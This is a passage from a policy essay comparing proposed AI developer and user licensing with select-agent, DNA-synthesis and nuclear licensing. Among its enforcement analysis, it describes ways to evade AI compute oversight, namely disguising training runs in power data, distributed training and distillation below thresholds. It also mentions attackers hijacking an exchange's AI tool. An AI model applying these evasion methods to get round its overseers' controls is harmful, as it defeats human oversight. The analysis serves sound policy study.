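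Registration figures are at least consistent with those accounts. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and approved transfers fell by half, from 463 to 231. But the three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, and the rules were partly meant to reduce the number of places that keep agents such as anthrax.

Researchers seem to accept regulation but dislike some of its requirements. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had used research money for required security upgrades. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the regulation. That survey probably did not include researchers who had quit over the rules.

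Many respondents also worried that an accidental violation would ruin their careers, which suggests that a license backed by criminal law can frighten careful people as well as reckless ones. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could have kept him out of a military career.

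### When the seller checks the customer

Companies that make DNA to order are in much the same position as the supplier that sold plague to Harris. A laboratory submits a genetic sequence and receives the DNA in the mail. Almost all of this trade is harmless, but Canadian virologists reported in a 2018 paper that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from fragments they had bought this way.

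A careful DNA seller compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. It then fills the order for a university virologist with a registered laboratory, but refuses someone who gives a home address and no explanation.

The select agent rules cover only part of this market. They apply to DNA that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, explains that they cover whole genomes but not shorter "sequences of concern." A buyer could therefore order pieces of a genome from several companies, none of which would see the full sequence.

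American sellers of synthetic DNA have mostly screened orders voluntarily, and through the end of 2025 no federal statute required them to. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require scientists with federal grants to use suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Until a rule binds every seller, those that screen face the same competitive pressure as AI companies that vet their users.

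In biology, governments often use funding conditions instead of licensing. In July 2026 the administration announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. It planned to start the policy in mid-November. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definitions would hinder the response to future outbreaks. The policy doesn't yet cover privately funded research, though officials are to explore ways to include it. A policy with the same gap in AI would miss nearly all frontier models, because they are privately funded.

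### Vials and weights

The nearest AI equivalent to a vial of plague is a copy of a dangerous model's weights, and a government could regulate it in a similar way. It could require companies to register every site that holds the weights, give the FBI the name of each employee with access, and get permission before moving a copy to another company. The Tier 1 rules on insiders would also fit, because an engineer who can copy the weights after hours poses much the same problem as Ivins did. A developer license could include all of these requirements, and the number of people involved would probably be manageable.

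Ordinary users of a closed model never hold the weights, so they are like customers ordering DNA. The host, like a DNA company, sees every request it receives and can refuse it. Both can miss a suspicious project if the customer splits it among several companies. Programs such as OpenAI's for biologists could still divide the screening as the select agent program does. The AI company could inspect a passport and ask an employer about the project, while the FBI searched its own records, which the company can't do.

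The comparison with pathogens weakens once somebody has a copy of the weights outside the system. Pathogens can multiply too, so counting vials does little to stop a skilled insider who needs only a trace. But growing and preparing them takes equipment and expertise. The Department of Justice believed that very few anthrax researchers in the country could have made spores as pure as those in the letters. Copying weights takes almost no skill, and the copy works as well as the original. A laboratory that leaves the select agent program must prove that it has destroyed or transferred its stock. A developer could show that it had deleted its weights from one server but would struggle to prove that no other copy existed.

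How well restricting access to a pathogen works also depends on whether people can get it elsewhere. Smallpox no longer circulates, so guarding the known stocks is very useful. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists whose criticism Morse discusses, accept that point but note that a trained person can isolate many other listed agents from nature. When only one closed AI model has a dangerous capability, restricting access to that model resembles guarding smallpox. Once an open-weight model catches up, it is more like guarding one laboratory's anthrax while the bacteria remain in the soil. That change can happen within months, so a list that officials review every two years would be too slow.

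The application process might also be too slow. Of the seven new institutions that the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019 and another in 2022. Some of that delay may have come from applicants who weren't ready, and the program can move faster on routine matters such as final inspection reports, which it took an average of 19 business days to issue in 2025. But an approval that took two years would be useless to a security firm that needed a model before attackers had an equivalent.

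What needs a license is also easier to define in biology than in AI. A regulation can name *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, and a laboratory can test whether it has some. The program sometimes exempts weakened strains on request. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack, and users may be able to restore an ability that a developer has removed from an open-weight model.

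The program's early mistake, which is easier to avoid, was that its 2005 rules applied the same controls to every listed agent. Critics complained that this made legitimate work with the less dangerous agents needlessly difficult. Stricter rules for the most dangerous agents did not take effect until 2012. An AI law could have tiers from the start, with the equivalent of FBI checks and insider monitoring only for the few capabilities that could cause mass harm.

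## How nuclear plants, operators and materials are licensed

American nuclear law requires more separate permissions than the select agent program, which licenses laboratories and clears the people who work in them. A power company needs a license for its reactor, each person who operates the controls needs their own, and separate rules cover anyone who holds radioactive material or ships it abroad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, issues most of these licenses under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

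| License | Rules | Who needs it | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Part 50 | A company that builds or runs a reactor | A safe design and site, and the ability to run the plant |
| Operator | Part 55 | Anyone who works a reactor's controls or directs those who do | Skill, health and a job at the plant |
| Material | Part 30 for radioactive by-products, Part 70 for plutonium and enriched uranium | Anyone who holds or uses the material | A legitimate use, training and safe storage |
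| Export | Part 110 | Anyone who sends nuclear equipment or material abroad | An acceptable recipient, quantity and purpose |

### The plant and the people at its controls

Under Part 50, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating license. The Ban Superintelligence Act would also have two stages, a permit to develop a model and a later approval to deploy it. An applicant could spend a fortune on the first stage and then fail the second. Since 1989, reactor companies have been able to avoid this risk by applying under Part 52 for a combined license, which eCFR defines as a construction permit and an operating license together, with conditions.

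The people who operate a reactor need their own licenses, separate from the company's. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* requires the employer to certify that the plant needs another operator and to ask the NRC to test each applicant. The applicant must already have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or on a simulator, and must then pass a written exam, an operating test and a medical examination. The wait to reapply is two months after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after any later one. The license lasts six years but ends sooner if the operator leaves the job. An AI user license could work the same way and lapse when a virologist leaves the laboratory that vouched for them.

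In March 2026 the NRC finished a third set of plant rules, Part 53, which lets some operators work without applying individually for a license. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* automatically licenses anyone whose job is to operate the controls of certain plants, and lets the NRC suspend that license for dangerous conduct or drug use. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* limits these automatic licenses to plants that can handle accidents without human help and whose safety features can't be disabled by a credible human mistake.

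The NRC examines operators less when a reactor's design protects the public from their mistakes. AI regulators could similarly require no license to use models that reliably lack a dangerous capability. But an AI model's safeguards also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them.

### General and specific licenses

NRC's *Types of licenses* distinguishes two kinds of license for radioactive by-products. A specific license goes to a named applicant whose application the NRC has approved. A general license is a regulation that authorizes a class of people to carry out an activity under set conditions. Apart from listed exemptions, federal regulations prohibit making, transferring, owning or using these by-products without a specific or general license (eCFR).

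Household smoke detectors are exempt from licensing. NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* lists luminous safety devices in aircraft and certain laboratory tests among the uses covered by a general license. A hospital that treats cancer with cobalt-60 needs a specific license. The NRC had about 2,700 specific licenses in force in May 2026 (NRC, 2026), and 40 "agreement states," which run their own programs under NRC oversight, regulated about 20,000 more licensees.

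A general license works more like a standing rule than an ordinary license, since nobody has to obtain it, though the NRC can withdraw it from one person. In May the agency proposed a middle option, the standard general license, for portable gauges and some medical uses. Holders would register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the conditions. An AI law could similarly let registered firms analyze malicious software and require individual approval only for those that want a model to write exploits.

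Export rules show how a regulator can use quantity to decide when an exporter must apply for a license. Under Part 110 (eCFR), a general license lets anyone send up to one gram of plutonium per shipment to most countries without applying, with a limit of 100 grams per country each year. It excludes six embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and ten restricted ones, including India, Israel and Pakistan. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to believe the material will be used for purposes such as enrichment, which can lead to a bomb.

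Larger exports need a specific license. The exporter must name the recipients and describe what they will do with the material. The White House and federal departments review exports of more than 10 grams of plutonium, and the NRC's commissioners personally review those above 5 kilograms. For reactors and nuclear material, the recipient country must accept international inspections, rule out explosive uses and provide adequate security.

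### Counting plutonium

The international inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Countries report what they hold, and inspectors compare the reports with plant records, measure samples, and install cameras and seals.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plutonium figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it is higher than the about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. At the general export license's limit of 100 grams a year, one country would need 80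 years to collect a significant quantity of plutonium.

Inspectors can easily count the fuel at an ordinary power plant because it comes in numbered assemblies several meters long. A spent assembly contains perhaps 4 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so they have to notice if two are missing.

It is much harder at a plant that handles plutonium as powder. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 400, ships 420 and finds 77 in stock at the end:

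Missing material = 100 + 400 − 420 − 77 = 3 kg

The shortfall could be due to theft or imprecise measurement. The IAEA expects a plutonium fuel plant to measure its balance with a standard error of about 0.5% of the material it processes, which here is 2 kilograms. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of cases, they investigate any shortfall above about 3.3 kilograms, so they would not investigate this one. If someone had stolen a significant quantity, the shortfall would exceed 3.3 kilograms about 99% of the time.

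At a factory ten times larger, the standard error would grow to 20 kilograms and the alarm level to 33, so the same theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about 11% of the time. Inspectors at large plants therefore take stock more often and depend heavily on cameras and seals. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the discrepancy had reached about 70 kilograms by 1994, nearly nine significant quantities. Most of it was plutonium dust stuck inside the equipment.

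Accounting also covers only the material that inspectors know about. Iraq pursued a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but a country must agree to them.

### The undercover tests

A licensing office also has to tell a real applicant from an invented one. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, have tested whether the NRC and the states can do this by trying to get material for a "dirty bomb," which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The IAEA ranks such material in five categories by how dangerous the quantity is. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that a category 3 quantity can permanently injure someone who handles it for several hours. Category 2 starts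 at ten times the category 3 minimum.

In the first test, described in *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), investigators used two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 one applied to the NRC for a license to own a type of machine common on construction sites that contains a small radioactive source. An NRC examiner phoned and asked the company to certify that it would return the machines to its office between jobs. It had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification. The license arrived in the mail about four weeks after they applied.

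The license was an ordinary sheet of paper with a color seal. Investigators altered it to remove the limit on quantity and faxed it to two suppliers, who both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many machines as requested, with a volume discount. Together the orders would have contained enough radioactive material to reach category 3. The investigators' second company had applied to an agreement state, but they withdrew the application when the examiner said she would visit before approving anything.

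The NRC suspended its licensing program when it learned of the test, and within two weeks it issued guidance to help examiners decide when to visit applicants. It later directed its own offices and the states to visit all unknown applicants.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators tested the visits in 2015 by setting up three fictitious companies and renting a space for each, which they left empty. Officials visited two of the companies and refused them licenses. The official who visited the third accepted its assurances and granted a license, which investigators used to get commitments for smaller orders that added up to a category 2 quantity. The NRC responded with training and, in 2019, clearer rules for the visits.

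In the third test, investigators bypassed the regulator. They set up five shell companies in four states, gave them websites, and forged licenses from images found online. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two vendors took payment and shipped category 3 quantities, which an investigator turned away on delivery. The NRC says another order failed because somebody recognized the license as a fake. Vendors must check licenses for categories 1 and 2 with the regulator or in an NRC database, but for category 3 they can rely on a copy from the customer.

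The obvious fix was to require vendors to call the regulator to verify licenses. NRC officials told GAO that they could order this quickly but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. Staff wrote a rule instead, which failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. The Federal Register notice (2024) says only that the Commission was "unable to reach a decision." GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on verification and had postponed tests of codes that would make licenses harder to forge.

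The two agencies disagree about what counts as harm. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judged dirty bombs mainly by prompt deaths and radiation injuries, and considered its current rules sufficient. A bomb made with a category 3 quantity of material is a modest threat by that standard. GAO also counts evacuation and cleanup, and cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. A government that licensed AI capabilities would also have to decide what counts as harm, since a cyberattack can cost billions without killing anyone.

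Company access programs for AI avoid one of these weaknesses, forged licenses. Anthropic both approves the user and runs the model, so it can check its own records instead of trusting a faxed license. If a government issued user licenses that dozens of hosts had to honor, forgery would become a problem again unless every host checked with the issuer. The programs are more vulnerable to companies that exist only on paper, because they rely largely on documents and identity checks. Governments could commission undercover applications to find out how often a fictitious security firm is approved.

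Even perfect checks on license applicants would not prevent every theft or act of sabotage. NRC officials counted 34 thefts and acts of sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material between 1990 and 2022. In one case, a technician in Arizona stole three radioactive devices from his workplace in 2019. According to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a shopping mall, but the police arrested him first.

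### What reactor licensing cost

Opponents of licensing often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators smothered. Getting approval for a new reactor has been slow and expensive. GAO estimated in 2015 that designing a reactor and getting it certified or licensed could cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The NRC's fees made up only $50 million to $75 million of that. NuScale, which designs small water-cooled reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its application. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished the technical review in August 2020, and completed the certification in early 2023.

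Those totals overstate the cost of regulation, because a careful company would do much of the engineering and testing anyway. But the fees put unusual designs at a disadvantage. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains that Congress requires the agency to recover about 100% of its budget, with some exclusions, from the companies it regulates. The NRC bills applicants for staff time, so a company with an unfamiliar design pays for the time staff spend learning about it. Fixed caps on these fees took effect only in August 2026.

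The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says the licensing process is so inefficient that only two reactors became operational under it in nearly 40 years. That count matches Part 52, the combined license route, but leaves out reactors that utilities had begun building earlier under Part 50, such as Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which began operating in 2016.

It is also a poor measure of what licensing prevented. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses for 14 reactors at eight sites, and utilities finished only the two at Vogtle in Georgia. They abandoned two more in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never began serious construction on the other ten. Natural gas had become cheap, and demand for electricity had stopped growing. The Vogtle license took about four years. Construction took about eleven and cost more than twice the original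 budget. NuScale's first customers also canceled their project in 2023, after the NRC had certified the design, because the expected price of the power had risen too far.

Regulation accounts for some of the construction cost too, though apparently not most of it. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study in the journal *Joule* that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy safety rules, so these expenses can't be fully separated from the cost of regulation.

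There is better evidence that licensing suppressed new designs than that it suppressed nuclear power in general. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC tailored Parts 50 and 52 to reactors cooled by ordinary water, and that they fit many newer designs badly. Companies with gas-cooled or molten-salt reactors had to request exemptions from rules about equipment their designs didn't include. Congress ordered a more flexible system in 2019, and the NRC took until March 2026 to finish it, though this was more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

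The size of this effect is hard to measure because designs that nobody submitted leave no record. Other countries provide a rough check. Russia runs two large reactors cooled with liquid sodium, and China has one cooled with helium, but both countries have built mostly water-cooled plants under their own regulators. American rules probably delayed the alternatives, but those designs were also harder to build and sell.

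An AI license could repeat this mistake if its tests assumed that every dangerous model was a large language model trained in one long run. Licensing delays would also do more harm in AI, because few models remain at the frontier for even one year, while a reactor design can stay in use for decades.

### A significant quantity of chips

Nuclear licensing depends on physical facts about nuclear materials and how they are produced. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and enriching it takes specialized machines. Plutonium comes from reactors, which are hard to hide. Both materials are heavy and radioactive, and removing a kilogram from a building reduces the amount left there.

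AI chips share some of these traits. One company makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a regulator could number each chip. The equivalent of a significant quantity would be roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, which could reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the American bills in 90 days. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that, so one chip would complete about 3 × 10^21 operations in that time. Running all 32,000 would use as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes, so the site would be hard to conceal.

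The largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so 32,000 chips is around 0.16% of the total. That share is close to the one at the larger plutonium factory, where inspectors look for 8 kilograms in 4,000, or 0.2%. Chips are easier to check in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly.

But inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. A customer can rent chips in another country, as Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand, and the inventory there would still balance. Inspectors can swab a surface for traces of enriched uranium, but a chip keeps no record of what it computed unless someone builds in a check. Better algorithms would also shrink the significant quantity of chips, though they don't reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb. If the computing needed to train language models fell as fast as it did for image recognition,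 44-fold in seven years, the significant quantity would fall from 32,000 chips to about 730.

Even with perfect measurements, this accounting would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Suppose a company holds one copy at the start of the year, receives none, ships none and holds one at the end. The missing amount is zero, even if an intruder copied the file in March. The equation works for plutonium because stolen plutonium is no longer in the inventory. A model with a trillion parameters can also fit on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars, and it emits nothing that a detector at the door could pick up.

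A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. One or two eight-chip servers can run many large models for a small group, and an inspector looking for 32,000 chips would not notice them.

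## Which license can be enforced

To enforce a developer license, officials have to find large training runs. A large run takes a building full of chips, which is hard to hide, but a regulator outside the data center can't see what the chips are computing. Whoever enforces a user license has to judge people, and nobody can see a person's intentions until they act on them, though the host of a closed model can read everything a user asks for.

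### Twenty-nine thousand chips

A compute threshold makes training visible because any given number of operations takes a certain amount of equipment and time. If each H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 10^26 operations in the American bills take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million.

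An order of that size leaves records, and the site that holds the chips is easy to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The site in the example would draw nearly three times that much. Analysts recognize a data center mainly by its cooling equipment.

Researchers have had more success tracing chips to their owners through paperwork than finding the buildings that house them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and 290,000 would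 be enough to do ten runs like the one in the example.

A regulator that knows where the chips are still has to tell training apart from ordinary use, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one approach, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which protects the company's secrets.

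Another way to detect training is to measure a site's electricity use. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work through a step together, exchange results and start the next step, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the whole site could detect this pattern. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

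Seven of the eight ways tested to disguise a run failed. The eighth hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. Real data centers may be messier than simulated ones, but a meter is simple equipment, and an inspector who installs one doesn't have to rely on what the operator reports.

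All this works best with a high threshold. At the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, the same calculation gives 2,900 chips, and satellites might well miss a site that small. Regulators would have to depend more on developers' own notices and cloud companies' records.

### When the same ability takes fewer chips

A compute threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the same ability takes less computing every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that this requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and suggests that better training data may explain most of the decline. It also notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

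Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. For each of several scores, that analysis fits a trend to the models that reached the score with less computing than any before them. It then combines the trends using subjective weights, so another analyst could reasonably get a different answer from the same data.

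The table applies three rates from that range to the example. It shows how many chips a developer would need to match, in 100 days, an ability that takes 29,000 chips today.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 times | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60 times | 29,000 | 480 | 8 |

The site drops below 10,000 chips, where satellites become unreliable, after about a year at the slowest rate and about three months at the fastest. The figure of eight chips is a rough extrapolation of a very uncertain trend over two years. But even the slowest rate is a problem for a threshold that Congress sets once and never updates.

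New abilities still tend to appear first at huge sites, so a threshold is better at catching the first developers to reach an ability than those who follow. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to catch the later ones. Bommasani and colleagues, who consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, recommend building in ways to update the number or replace the measure. The FRONTIER Act would make such updates harder, since officials could raise its threshold but not lower it.

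If regulators lower the threshold, they have to watch more and smaller sites, and Barnett expects that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also mean restricting some research. Barnett wants governments to keep that option open. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose licensing, predict much the same escalation and treat it as a reason not to start. The two sides largely agree that a compute-based license would need increasingly strict controls to last, but they disagree about whether the danger justifies those controls.

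A lower threshold is also cheaper to evade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates that a developer that dispersed its hardware to avoid registration would need about $31 million of equipment to pass 10^25 operations, but $3.8 billion to pass 10^26. A regulator would probably already know of any developer that could afford to evade the license at the higher threshold.

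Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can keep a developer under a threshold without any advance in training methods. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the original training, and a simple threshold counts only the new model's training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could use distillation to get comparable abilities while staying below a threshold. It also puts the computing needed for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, at typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. In the example, 1% is 290 chips for 100 days, so someone who adapts a published model to a specialized field would stay far below the threshold.

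The company that hosts the stronger model is best placed to notice distillation, because the developer doing it needs a great many of that model's answers. Checks on customers can therefore help enforce a developer license. If the White House science adviser is right that Moonshot distilled one of Anthropic's models, better customer checks would have done more to prevent it than a limit on Moonshot's computing power.

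Thresholds also ignore what happens after training. A model that uses more computing to answer a question, a stage called inference, can often solve harder problems. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold rules, finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Regulators could add capability tests, which would catch a small but dangerous model if its developer submitted it. They would still need another way to find developers that didn't submit their models.

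### Training abroad

An American developer license would cover most of the world's AI computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of new computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and developers in China don't need an American license to publish them.

Ten percent is also more than enough to train a few frontier models. Of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. If each were as fast as an H100, they could carry out 38 runs like the one in the example at once. Export controls can make such runs slower and more expensive, but a country can reach a fixed threshold with a far smaller share of the chips than America has.

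The United States could try to make other countries adopt licensing by controlling which chips they can import. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries whose rules for frontier developers had passed an international inspection could buy the most advanced chips. The paper compares this favorably with nuclear controls because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

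Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the narrow supply chain makes new chips easy to track. Finding chips that countries already have is much harder, and they expect this part of enforcement to fail first as violations require less computing. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible. Barnett adds political obstacles, such as smuggling, governments that refuse inspection, and military data centers that no country wants its rivals to enter. Without access to a military site, inspectors can't rule out a training run there, even if the chips are doing something else.

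### Chips that need a license

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that won't perform a very large run without a renewable digital license. A government could require these chips instead of searching for unlicensed runs. Each chip sits inside a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. The developer loads the license onto these second processors, which communicate with each other so that thousands of chips working on the same model count as one run. They block the run if it passes the size threshold without a valid license.

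The processors would also need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, or they would stop working. The authority could use these updates to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, without finding or replacing any hardware. It could shorten the interval between updates in an emergency and lengthen it in calm periods. The processors can also report simple facts, such as that a run stayed below the threshold, without revealing how the developer trained the model.

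Trying to open the enclosure triggers a mechanism that erases the chip's secret keys, without which the chip can no longer prove anything about its work. A stricter version also destroys the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The design has to withstand the intelligence services of a hostile country, which could work on the chip in their own laboratory for as long as they liked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expresses confidence that some version is feasible but concedes that early versions may be less secure and enforce only simpler rules.

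An update can't add the enclosure to the 20 million chips already in use. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. If that continued and every new chip had the lock, about half of all capacity would have it after nine months and about 94% after three years. But the old chips would still exist, and if they were as fast as H100s, they could support almost 700 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. The lock would therefore work best on the largest runs, whose developers need the newest chips.

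The same hardware could help enforce conditions on use. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place, which would let a foreign host serve customers without being able to copy the weights. This would protect only models whose developers chose to encrypt them or were required to by a license. It would not restrict the use of weights that are already public.

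### Screening a million applicants

Satellite images can't show which applicants for a user license are dangerous. The reviewer starts with an identity check like Anthropic's. If the check works, it establishes that the person exists and is the one applying. If a rule depends on nationality, as a US restriction did in 2026, the reviewer also needs proof of citizenship.

False identities are the first weakness. An applicant can forge a document or use a real one that belongs to someone else. Official registration doesn't prove that a company does any business, and undercover investigators have obtained a license for nuclear material for a firm that existed only on paper. Reviewers do better when they check directly with the employer or the body that issued a certificate, but this takes longer than looking at a scan.

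A few dangerous people are hard to find in a large crowd, even with a very good check. Suppose, for illustration, that one million people apply for access to a model's hacking abilities and ten of them plan attacks. The check catches 95% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 10 | 999,990 |
| **Refused** | 9.5 | about 20,000 |
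| **Approved** | 0.5 | about 980,000 |

On average, one attacker gets through in every two rounds of a million applications. Each round also turns away about 20,000 honest people, or roughly 2,100 for every attacker it stops. Almost everyone refused would be honest, so it would be unfair to treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion.

A single attacker with a powerful model could do enormous damage, so 20,000 refusals might be justified, depending on what honest users lose. If most of them can get the help they need from a weaker model or a finished product, they lose little. If they are defending hospitals, refusing them leaves weaknesses for attackers to find.

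Appeals would help honest applicants but could let more attackers through. If reviewers spent two hours on each refusal, approved 90% of the honest people and mistakenly approved 5% of the attackers, the number of honest people refused would fall from 20,000 to 2,000. The number of attackers who get through would roughly double, to about one a round. The appeals would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 full-time reviewers.

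Screening fewer people works better than making the check slightly more accurate. If finished security products met the needs of 900,000 of the honest applicants, the same check would wrongly refuse about 2,000 people instead of 20,000, without letting in any more attackers. Reviewers could also spend ten times as long on each case.

The difference in cost between the two licenses is clearest in staffing. Reviewing the million initial user applications would take 250 people working for a year, even at half an hour each. With the same number of staff, a regulator could assign 25 people to each of ten frontier developers and get to know each company very well. User checks are cheap per person, and companies can charge customers for them, but their total cost grows with the number of users, while the cost of overseeing developers depends mainly on how many companies can afford to train a frontier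 model.

### After the approval

An identity check verifies the applicant only on the day they apply. Six months later, someone else may be using the account, or the same person may have different intentions.

A thief who steals an approved account gets its owner's access. Security conditions like Anthropic's make this harder, and hosts can ask users to prove their identity again when someone suddenly logs in to an account from another country.

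Hackers can also target an approved company's own systems. Those who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked one of its AI tools in the process, according to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation.

Resale is harder to detect because the account's owner is cooperating. An approved firm might sell its access outright, or offer a service that effectively lets customers direct the model. The host sees only the firm's account, but it can still detect resale from the number and variety of requests. Larch Street Security, the invented nine-person company, might work for three clients in a month. If its account started sending requests day and night about a hundred unrelated companies, the host would have good reason to call. The host might not notice a firm that sold access to a single customer.

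Approved insiders are the hardest case because they have real jobs and credentials. The Justice Department believed that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was such an insider. A penetration tester who attacks a hospital without permission uses the same methods as on an authorized job. A host could reduce this risk by requiring firms to register each job and upload the client's written permission, then checking that the systems the tester asks about are the ones named in the contract. This would take honest testers some time, and clients would have to trust the host with a list of who was testing them and when.

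Hosts can also look for misuse in users' requests, but the number of users again makes this difficult. If a million approved users each sent 20 requests a day, and an automated filter wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, staff would have 2,000 false alarms to review every day. They could concentrate on accounts with several flags, but they might then miss an attacker who needs only one useful answer.

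Missing an attacker undermines user licensing less than missing a training run undermines developer licensing. The attacker can use the model only until somebody notices and closes the account. An unlicensed developer can publish the weights, and nobody can recall them. But training runs are few, slow and expensive, so a regulator has weeks or months to find each one, while a host may have only the seconds between a request and an answer to catch an attacker.

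### How long a capability stays behind a license

Both licenses become much less effective at controlling a capability once an open-weight model has it, because people can download that model regardless of how a regulator treats closed models. The open-weight lag therefore limits how long either license can work. This lag is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight model to match it.

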